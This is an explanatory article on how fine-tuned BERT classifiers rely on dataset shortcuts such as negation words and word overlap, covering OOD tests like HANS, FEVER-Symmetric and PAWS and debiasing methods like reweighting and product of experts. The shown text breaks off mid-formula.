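# Hard and soft masking of shortcut samples in fine-tuned BERT classifiers

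## What is a shortcut sample, and how do tests reveal that BERT relies on it?

Hard masking and soft masking are two ways of training a text classifier, usually BERT (a language model Google released in 2018), to depend less on superficial cues. These cues are words or patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. For example, a classifier may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears. It then scores well on held-out data from the same source but fails on text where "not" doesn't signal a contradiction. Masking methods blank out the suspect words during training, either every time (hard masking) or with some probability (soft masking). *DBR*, short for Divergence Based Regularization (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), provides the main comparison of the two, on three language tasks.

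### How BERT learns a task

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer recomputes every token's vector using all the others. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the network. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable parameters. Every input starts with the CLS token (for "classification"), which stands for no word and whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole input. When a task involves two sentences, both go into a single input with a separator between them.

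Training happens in two stages. Pre-training uses unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia: the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of those with a special MASK token, and trains the network to predict the original words from their context. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a particular task with labelled examples. It adds one new layer, which turns the CLS vector into a score $z_k$ for each possible label $k$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

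$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a sample is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, both pretrained and new, to reduce the average loss.

This loss rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. If a crude rule already gives most samples a low loss, training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything better. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) makes this point about statistical learners in general. The MASK token is normally unused after pre-training, but masking methods use it again because it is a ready-made way to hide a word from BERT.

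### Shortcuts and shortcut samples

Natural language inference gives the clearest examples. In this task a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, print this pair:

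- Premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."
- Hypothesis: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The label is contradiction. A human reader infers this from the fact that people who sell sticks take money for them. A classifier can predict it using only the word "not", because the people who wrote the hypotheses often produced a false sentence by adding a negation. If the hypothesis is changed to "The woman is not alone," the premise entails it, but a classifier that relies on "not" will still predict contradiction.

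A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation can fail on other data. A shortcut sample is a training sample whose label a classifier could predict from shortcuts alone. Such a sample can still be valid. The bamboo pair, for example, has the correct label, and "not" contributes to its meaning. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of samples, which pairs certain words with certain labels far too often.

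The skew can be severe. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurred only in samples labeled contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) looks at the opposite case, entailment pairs that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These make up 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, or under 1%, so a classifier could get them all wrong with little change in its average loss.

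A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still score well on an in-distribution (ID) test set. This data is held out from training but collected in the same way as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different source or procedure. The OOD sets below are all designed to make a known shortcut give wrong answers. When a classifier does well on the ID set and badly on the OOD set, and its errors are the ones the shortcut would produce, reliance on the shortcut is the most likely explanation.

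### Inference: MNLI, HANS and MNLI-hard

The usual training set for inference is MNLI, also written MultiNLI, from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). It contains 433,000 sentence pairs and covers ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. In a typical contradiction, the premise is "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis, which contains a negation, is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Random guessing scores about 33%, and always choosing the most common label scores about 36%.

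Only five of the genres occur in the training data. The other five make up the "mismatched" test data, and Li and colleagues use the mismatched development set as their ID test. The term "ID" is slightly loose here, since the model hasn't trained on these genres. But workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions, so their writing habits carry over to the new genres.

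McCoy and colleagues built HANS to target word overlap. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from its premise usually follows from that premise. The researchers counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. HANS tests three versions of the rule.

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
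- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

For each version of the overlap rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. Guessing scores 50%. A classifier that always follows the overlap rule also scores 50%, because the rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs.

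In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, BERT labelled most HANS pairs as entailment, whether or not they were. It scored between 95% and 99% on the three groups of entailment pairs and between 4% and 16% on the three groups of non-entailment pairs. It got none right where the template swapped subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"). Human annotators find HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76% among crowd workers and 97% among linguists. But the crowd workers' errors fell almost evenly on the two labels, so difficulty alone does not explain why BERT's errors fell mostly on non-entailment pairs.

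A lack of capacity doesn't explain BERT's failure on HANS either. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, raised BERT's score on HANS to nearly 100%. The new pairs followed the same templates as the test, so the result doesn't prove general understanding, but it does suggest that the original training data had too few examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

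MNLI-hard targets cues in the hypothesis, such as negation words. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only counts of words and word pairs. It still labelled 53.9% of the matched test set and 52.3% of the mismatched one correctly. They then split each test set into "easy" items, which this classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. To take an invented example, the pair "The shop sold its last ticket at noon" and "There were no tickets in the afternoon" would probably be hard, because "no" suggests contradiction but the correct label is entailment. The hard part still has three labels, so guessing gives about 33%. It is a milder test than HANS because it consists of ordinary MNLI pairs, and it screens out only the cues that one simple classifier picked up.

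### Fact verification: FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric

In fact verification, a classifier receives a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. The training data is the FEVER dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Its annotators extracted claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or by substituting one person or place for another. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not", so the organisers redesigned the interface to highlight altered claims that contained the word, to discourage them.

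In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labeled "refutes", although only about a fifth of the training claims carry that label. The figure was 90% in the development set. A BERT classifier given only the claims, without the evidence, reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

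Their remedy on the testing side was FEVER-Symmetric. For an existing pair of claim and evidence, the authors wrote by hand a second pair with the same label and the opposite facts. Crossing the two pairs gives two more, with the label reversed. One of their examples works out like this:

| Evidence | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Refutes |
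| He played for the Giants and no other team. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Refutes |
| He played for the Giants and no other team. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Supports |
| He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Supports |

Each claim and each piece of evidence occurs once with each label, so no phrase in either one can predict the label on its own. A classifier that ignores the evidence can do no better than 50%, the same as guessing. This is the tidiest of the designs described here because it cancels every claim-only cue, including ones nobody has noticed.

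The set is small. Schuster and colleagues started from 239 pairs and ended with 956. Later papers report scores on two versions. Li and colleagues give the size of each as 712 items, while *ProoFVer* (2021) describes a release of 1,420 items, 708 for development and 712 for testing. BERT-base's scores on version 1 also differ somewhat between papers. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) gives 55.1%, and Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych give 57.9% in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020). Both papers put its accuracy on the FEVER development set close to 86%.

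### Paraphrase identification: Quora Question Pairs and PAWS

Quora, a question-and-answer website, published a large collection of question pairs labeled by whether they ask the same thing. Joshua New, in *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*, cites a duplicate pair in which one question is "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and the other rewords it. According to *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark that includes this dataset, 63% of the pairs are not duplicates. Always answering "not duplicate" therefore gives 63% accuracy, while a coin toss gives 50% on average.

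The shortcut is again word overlap, which here suggests "duplicate". The non-duplicates in Quora's collection are mostly questions on related subjects, and few of them use the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found about 1,000 pairs with identical words in a different order, and only 20% of those were non-duplicates. Utama and colleagues found that a small classifier using only overlap features labelled almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. It was both correct and more than 80% confident on 53% of all the pairs, compared with 12% for MNLI, so shortcut samples make up a far larger part of the Quora data.

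PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) supplies the missing cases. For its Quora part, Zhang and colleagues used a program to rearrange the words in real questions. The program tagged each word by its grammatical role, swapped only words with the same tag, and kept a new sentence only if a language model rated it nearly as natural as the original. Human annotators corrected or rejected the results. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the team kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. A typical non-duplicate pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

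The Quora test portion has 677 pairs, and a coin toss would again score 50%. About 31% of the Quora pairs are true paraphrases, so a classifier that always answered "duplicate" would score about 31%, and one that always answered "not duplicate" would score about 69%.

### The gap

Li and colleagues list the following accuracies for BERT-base after ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to remove shortcuts. The guessing scores assume a random choice among the labels.

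| Training data | Test set | Type | Guessing (%) | BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, mismatched | ID | 33 | 84.5 |
| MNLI | HANS | OOD | 50 | 62.4 |
| MNLI | MNLI-hard | OOD | 33 | 77.0 |
| FEVER | FEVER development set | ID | 33 | 85.6 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | OOD | 50 | 55.1 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | OOD | 50 | 63.1 |
| Quora pairs | Quora development set | ID | 50 | 91.0 |
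| Quora pairs | PAWS | OOD | 50 | 33.5 |

The drop from 84.5% on MNLI to 62.4% on HANS is larger than it looks, because random guessing scores higher on HANS. BERT-base beats chance by about 51 points on MNLI and by 12 on HANS. The HANS score also varies between training runs. Utama and colleagues got an average of 61.1% over five runs, while the six group scores in McCoy and colleagues' original experiment average about 55%.

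Results on PAWS are the clearest evidence of a shortcut. BERT's accuracy of 33.5% is well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, and close to the score for answering "duplicate" every time. Utama and colleagues found 96.9% accuracy on the duplicates and 9.8% on the non-duplicates. As with HANS, suitable training data recovered most of the lost accuracy. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training set, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS and did no worse on the Quora test.

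The size of each drop depends partly on the share of counterexamples in the test set, which is half in HANS and more than two thirds in the Quora part of PAWS. The drops therefore do not rank the tasks by how much BERT relies on shortcuts in each. All the scores in the table come from a 2018 model that is small by present standards.

### Three ways to weaken a shortcut

Adding counterexamples works when someone knows the shortcut and has the resources to write or generate the data. The alternative is to keep the training data and change how the classifier learns from it, often using a bias-only model, a deliberately limited classifier that identifies the shortcut samples. Down-weighting reduces a sample's contribution to the training loss without changing its text. Hard masking replaces the suspected shortcut tokens in every training sample with a mask. Soft masking masks those tokens at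 random, with a probability equal to the sample's shortcut degree, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how strongly the sample depends on shortcuts. Both methods mask words in the input, whereas some other debiasing methods use "masking" to mean switching off weights inside the network.

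## How do methods find shortcut samples and give them less weight?

Down-weighting works in two stages. First, a bias-only model assigns every training sample a probability for each label. If the model gives the correct label a high probability, the sample is probably a shortcut sample, since the bias-only model can use little besides shortcuts. The main model, which is BERT in most of these experiments, then trains on the same data with a loss that reduces the influence of such samples. Only the main model makes predictions at test time. In the formulas below, $b_k$ is the bias-only model's probability for label $k$, $p_k$ is the main model's, and $y$ is the correct label.

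### Building a bias-only model

Researchers who already know the shortcut can build the bias-only model around it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) did this for word overlap in MNLI. Its bias-only model is a linear classifier whose only inputs are five numbers computed from the premise and hypothesis. Three describe direct overlap: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, and what percentage of them do. The other two use word vectors to measure how much the two sentences' words differ in meaning. The classifier had to give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, so it could only separate entailment from the other two classes.

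Another option is to train a classifier on only part of the input, like the hypothesis-only and claim-only classifiers from the previous section. Researchers don't have to list the cues, but they need to know which part of the input contains them. Such a classifier also misses word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences.

Two further designs need no knowledge of the shortcut, because they rely on shortcuts being easier to learn than the task. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the bias-only model is TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 2 layers and about 4 million parameters. After fine-tuning on all of MNLI, it scored 67% on the matched development set. On HANS it got 99.8% of the entailment pairs right and 0.4% of the others, almost exactly what the overlap rule would produce. The researchers also categorized 1,000 training samples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence.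 Most fit one of the two well-known MNLI shortcuts, which TinyBERT had learned without being told about them. In 43% of the samples it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared many words.

However, the bias-only model must stay weak. In the same study, when a version ten times larger replaced TinyBERT, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailment half of HANS but 3% on the entailment half, and only 28% on MNLI, which is worse than random guessing. The larger bias-only model could solve too many samples, including ones that require genuine evidence, so the main model learned mostly from the samples that the larger model got wrong.

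The other design keeps the full-sized network and limits its training. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first tested the idea on an artificial shortcut. They added a number to 30% of the MNLI samples, and in most of these the number matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test samples where the number matched and nearly 0% where it didn't. For real shortcuts they fine-tuned a copy of BERT on 2,000 MNLI samples for three epochs (passes through the data), or on 500 Quora pairs for four. They chose these settings so that the copy would get 60% to 70% of the remaining training samples right and be more than 90% confident in nearly all its predictions.

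Ten copies trained this way on MNLI performed similarly, scoring 79–85% on samples that a simple overlap classifier gets right and 56–59% on those it gets wrong. The gap shows that they use overlap. But 56–59% is far above the 33% expected from guessing, so they had also learned something else, possibly other shortcuts or some genuine evidence. For the bias-only model in DBR, Li and colleagues combine a small network with brief training, using a single layer trained on 1,000 to 3,000 samples.

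*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar et al., 2021) attaches a small classifier to BERT's third layer instead of using a separate network. The vectors at that layer mostly reflect vocabulary and grammar. The classifier trains at the same time as the main model.

### Reweighting and removal

The simplest use of the bias-only model's output is to multiply each sample's loss by one minus the probability of the correct label:

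$$L = -(1 - b_y)\log p_y$$

If the bias-only model assigns 80% probability to a sample's correct label, the sample keeps 20% of its normal loss. If it assigns only 5%, the sample keeps 95%. Training therefore concentrates on samples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label or doesn't predict any label.

Several variants change how fast the weight falls. Debiased focal loss, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), raises the weight to a power $\gamma$, usually 2:

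$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the 80% sample keeps 4% of its loss. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. Ghaddar and colleagues reduce the weight only when $b_y$ exceeds 0.8. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also uses reweighting, despite its title. It divides each sample's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence.

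AFLite, the method of *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), deletes shortcut samples, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applies AFLite to questions about the order of events. It trains 20 simple classifiers on random subsets of the data, has each one predict the labels of the samples outside its subset, and removes any sample that the classifiers get right more than 80% of the time. The classifiers work on vectors from a pretrained language model, so AFLite can also catch shortcuts that nobody has described.

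Deletion gives no weight to a sample just above the cut-off and full weight to one just below it. It also discards any genuine evidence in the deleted samples. He, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, note that removal methods considerably lower in-distribution accuracy and that it is unclear what would count as a dataset free of shortcuts.

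### Product of experts

Reweighting uses only one number from the bias-only model, the probability of the correct label. Product of experts uses the whole distribution. During training it multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The loss is $-\log \hat p_y$, and training updates only the main model. If the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, the combined probability is high too, so the loss is small and the sample changes the main model little. If the bias-only model gives a wrong label a high probability, the main model has to outweigh it, so the sample has more influence than usual. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, it doesn't affect the combined probability, and the main model trains as usual.

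Clark and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Split a sample $x$ into its shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. Suppose that, once the label is known, the two parts tell nothing more about each other. Then the probability of label $k$ given the whole sample is

$$P(k \mid x) \propto P(k \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{P(k \mid x^{b})}{P(k)}$$

The bias-only model estimates $P(k \mid x^b)$. The term $P(k)$ drops out when all labels are equally common, as in MNLI. Training the product of the two models to match $P(k \mid x)$ should make the main model estimate $P(k \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction based on everything except the shortcut. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes much the same method, developed independently, as fitting what the biased model leaves unexplained.

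### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption can fail. Some samples contain signs that the shortcut won't work, and the main model may see those signs when the bias-only model does not. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model set the strength of the bias-only model for each sample:

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\, b_k^{\,g(x)}$$

Here the main model computes the number $g(x)$ from its last layer, using extra parameters learned during training. A softplus function keeps $g(x)$ from going negative, because a negative value would reverse the shortcut. At $g = 1$ the method is the same as product of experts, and at $g = 0$ the bias-only model has no effect.

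That second case is a loophole. The main model can learn the shortcut itself, set $g$ to zero everywhere and end up where ordinary training would have led. To discourage this, the researchers add an entropy penalty:

$$R = w\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big)$$

Entropy $H$ measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a bias-only model gives 80%, 15% and 5% to three labels, the entropy is 1.10 at $g = 0$ (where the distribution becomes uniform), 0.61 at $g = 1$ and 0.17 at $g = 2$. A larger $g$ therefore lowers the penalty. In one of the question-answering experiments, the average $g$ was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

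### Confidence regularization

All the methods so far reduce what the main model learns from shortcut samples. Utama and colleagues, in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted to keep those samples in use and limit only how confident the model becomes on them. They first fine-tune a copy of BERT in the ordinary way. This "teacher" gives each training sample a distribution $t$ over the labels, which they then flatten according to the bias-only model's output:

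$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}$$

The main model trains to match $s$ instead of the original label, with the loss $-\sum_k s_k \log p_k$. When $b_y$ is near zero, the teacher's distribution stays almost unchanged. When $b_y$ is near one, the target becomes almost uniform, and the main model learns to make low-confidence predictions. The method has no settings to tune, but, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out, it needs a fully trained teacher before the main training can start.

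As intended, the method kept accuracy on the MNLI development set at 84.3% and raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Most of that loss came from samples that the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the MNLI score but also brought back the poor result on HANS.

Learning from a teacher accounts for about 3 of the 8 points gained, even without the information about shortcuts. When the researchers trained BERT on the teacher's unflattened distribution, its HANS score still rose to 64.4%.

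When the main model was trained on the Quora data, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the non-duplicates in PAWS only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Shortcut samples make up so much of the Quora data that most of the targets are close to uniform and teach the model little. Product of experts raised accuracy on the non-duplicates to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on the duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (2026) also found that confidence regularization alone did little for question-answering accuracy on adversarial test sets.

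### One sample under three methods

The bamboo pair from the previous section shows how the methods differ. Its hypothesis, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", contradicts the premise. Suppose the three models give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Bias-only model | Main model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (correct) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
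| Entailment | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training gives a loss of $-\log 0.50 = 0.69$. Reweighting multiplies this by $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$, which leaves 0.14.

For product of experts, the three products are 0.40, 0.045 and 0.01. They add up to 0.455, so the combined probability of contradiction is $0.40/0.455 = 0.88$ and the loss is 0.13.

Confidence regularization raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 0.20, which gives 0.98, 0.60 and 0.46. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a target of 48% contradiction, 30% neutral and 22% entailment. The main model's prediction is already very close to this target.

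The losses aren't comparable, because a model that matches a flattened target perfectly still has a loss well above zero. It is better to compare how strongly the sample pushes up the main model's score for the correct label, which in ordinary training is $1 - p_y$. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for "The woman is not alone", which the premise entails. For this sample, we assume that the bias-only and main models give the same probabilities as before, since "not" is still there, and that the teacher gives 90% to entailment, 8% to contradiction and 2% to neutral.

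| Training method | Push when "not" predicts the correct label | Push when "not" misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reweighting | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Product of experts | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Confidence regularization | −0.02 | 0.69 |

All three methods make the misleading sample count for much more than the bamboo pair, but only product of experts makes it count for more than it would in ordinary training. If the main model later reaches 90% on the bamboo pair, reweighting and product of experts still push the score up by about 0.02. Confidence regularization pushes it down by 0.42, because 90% is far above the target.

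### Soft label encoding

He, Deng and colleagues also change the target, but they use no separate bias-only model. They fine-tune a BERT teacher in the ordinary way and treat high confidence as a sign of shortcuts. If the teacher's confidence $c$ on a sample exceeds 0.9, the sample gets a shortcut degree

$$s = \log_\alpha(c + \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings chosen in advance. The method then adds an extra label that stands for no real answer and moves a share $s$ of the target to it. With $s = 0.4$, the three-class label [0, 1, 0] becomes [0, 0.6, 0, 0.4]. The main model trains on the original labels for two epochs and on the altered ones after that. At test time it ignores the extra label.

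The method scored 68.1% on HANS, compared with 62.4% for ordinary BERT, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.2%. In fact verification, accuracy rose on both FEVER (from 85.6% to 87.5%) and version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric (from 55.1% to 60.3%).

Confidence is a crude measure of shortcut reliance, though. In the researchers' measurements, the teacher was more than 90% confident on over 90% of the ID samples and on around 80% of the OOD samples, where the shortcut doesn't help. This method can therefore mistake a genuinely easy sample for a shortcut sample.

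### Tests with artificial tokens

With real data, nobody knows exactly which samples contain a shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore put artificial ones into MNLI by adding a token, "0", "1" or "2", to the start of each hypothesis. The bias-only model saw only this token. In the OOD test set the token was random, so a model that relied on it would lose accuracy. The main model was a recurrent network, an older design than BERT. The experiment had three versions:

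- Indicator: the token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- Excluder: the token matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one of the three labels.
- Dependent: in 80% of the samples the first token matches the label nine times out of ten, and a "0" at the end of the hypothesis marks these samples. In the rest the first token is random, and the hypothesis ends in "1". The main model sees the marker at the end, but the bias-only model doesn't.

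These are the OOD accuracies, in percent. The last row is an upper limit, from a model trained with random tokens.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
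| No shortcut in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Every method worked on the Indicator version, but reweighting gained only about 2 points on the Excluder version. There, the token rules out one of the three labels, and the bias-only model gives the other two about 50% each. Almost every training sample therefore gets a weight of about one half, which has the same effect as not weighting them at all. Reweighting works by shifting weight from shortcut samples to other samples, and the token was misleading in only 3% of samples. Product of experts avoids this problem because it uses the bias-only model's full distribution over the labels. That distribution already rules out the third label, so the main model gains almost nothing by learning to do so.

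On the Dependent version, product of experts replaced the main model's bias towards the shortcut with a bias against it. When the hypothesis ended in "1", the first token was random, but the bias-only model still relied on it. The main model learned to use the "1" as a signal to offset this error by lowering its own probability for the label the token indicated. At test time there was no error to offset, but the main model still lowered that probability. It gave the indicated label 22.5% on average on these samples, compared with about 33% for a model that ignored the token.

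Learned-mixin gave the indicated label 34.5%. It had learned to set $g$ to almost exactly zero when the token was random and to about 1.9 when it was informative.

### BERT on HANS

The same methods ranked differently when Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with the overlap classifier as the bias-only model. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training method | HANS | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|
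| Ordinary | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.15 | 83.97 |

Reweighting, the weakest method on the artificial tokens, gained the most, and learned-mixin gained the least. MNLI does contain samples that go against the overlap rule, so reweighting can give them more relative weight. But its lead over product of experts is only 1.3 points, and results varied widely between training runs. Reweighting did little in the researchers' other experiments. On a test of questions about images, built so that the usual answer to each type of question changes, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.1%. Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty reached 52.1%, but the researchers chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

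The HANS average also hides a shift between the two halves of the test. According to figures collected in *Learning from others' mistakes*, ordinary BERT got 27% of the non-entailment pairs and 98% of the entailment pairs right. Clark and colleagues' product-of-experts model got 71% and 65%, a gain of 44 points on the first half and a loss of 33 on the second. Much of the change comes from the model predicting entailment less often. Its higher average shows that it also separates the two groups better than ordinary BERT, but the improvement is much smaller than the non-entailment score alone suggests.

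### When the bias-only model is overconfident

Product of experts in effect divides the shortcut's contribution out of the prediction, so the bias-only model's probabilities need to be accurate. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and samples containing a certain word are labeled "refutes" 80% of the time. For a sample with that word and no other evidence, an accurate bias-only model gives "refutes" 80%, and dividing that out correctly leaves the main model at 50%. If the bias-only model gives 95% instead, the division leaves $0.80/0.95$ for "refutes" against $0.20/0.05$ for the other label, which is a probability of about 17% for "refutes", so the main model learns to predict the opposite of the shortcut.

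A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved for the two-label case that, once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a certain threshold, a larger error means a worse debiased model. They also found that most of the bias-only models commonly used for MNLI and FEVER are poorly calibrated. The briefly trained models are an obvious example, since Utama and colleagues chose settings that gave over 90% confidence with 60% to 70% accuracy.

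The remedy is to calibrate the bias-only model between the two stages. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a constant, which changes how confident it is but not which label it picks. This raised product of experts from 68.1% to 69.1% on HANS and from 62.0% to 63.3% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, though these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction, gave 70.7% on HANS and 65.9% on FEVER-Symmetric. It also made the bias-only models more accurate, so better calibration may not fully explain the improvement. Learned-mixin did not benefit on HANS, where Dirichlet calibration lowered its score from 65.5% to 62.7%. Xiong and colleagues' theory doesn't cover learned-mixin, because $g$ already adjusts the bias-only model's strength.

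### Does BERT use the same words as the bias-only model?

Every method above assumes that BERT will use a shortcut on any sample the shortcut can solve. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested that assumption in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and FEVER in the ordinary way and compared it with two bias-only models, TinyBERT and a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or claim. They compared the models on "easy" samples, those that both BERT and the bias-only model classified correctly. These made up 55% to 67% of the validation data.

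To find out which words a model relied on, they removed one token at a time and recorded how much the score for the correct label fell:

$$e_j = z_y(x) - z_y(x \text{ without token } j)$$

This gives a list of numbers for each model, one per token. The researchers compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the same tokens matter most in both models. Two annotators then judged whether the models had used similar evidence on each of 1,000 samples. Cosine similarity matched their judgments well. A pair of lists they called similar scored higher than a pair they called different 93% to 97% of the time. The researchers used these judgments to set a similarity cut-off and applied it to all the easy samples.

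On MNLI, BERT relied on different words from the bias-only model in 32% of the easy samples, regardless of which bias-only model was used. On FEVER, the share was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MNLI sample, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT used the whole phrase "never worked" together with "worked" in the premise. Differences were most common where the evidence supports the claim and least common where it refutes it, which suggests that negation words drive many of BERT's "refutes" predictions. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting every sample a bias-only model can solve wastes training data, and suggest reducing the weight less for "supports" samples.

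They caution that BERT may use different words from the bias-only model and still rely on a shortcut that the bias-only model missed. For instance, a hypothesis-only model can't use word overlap, so a BERT that relied on overlap might well look different from it. They also did not retrain BERT with the supposedly wasted samples back at full weight, so the conclusion remains untested.

A follow-up by the same two researchers and a colleague came closer to such a test. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, compute token attributions, which are scores for how much each token contributes to a prediction, for both models during training. They use gradients for this, which is faster than removing tokens one by one. The cosine similarity $\rho$ between the two sets of scores then decides how to treat the sample:

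$$L = \rho^{*} L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1-\rho^{*})\,L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \rho^{*} = \rho^{\,\hat p_y^{\,\beta}}$$

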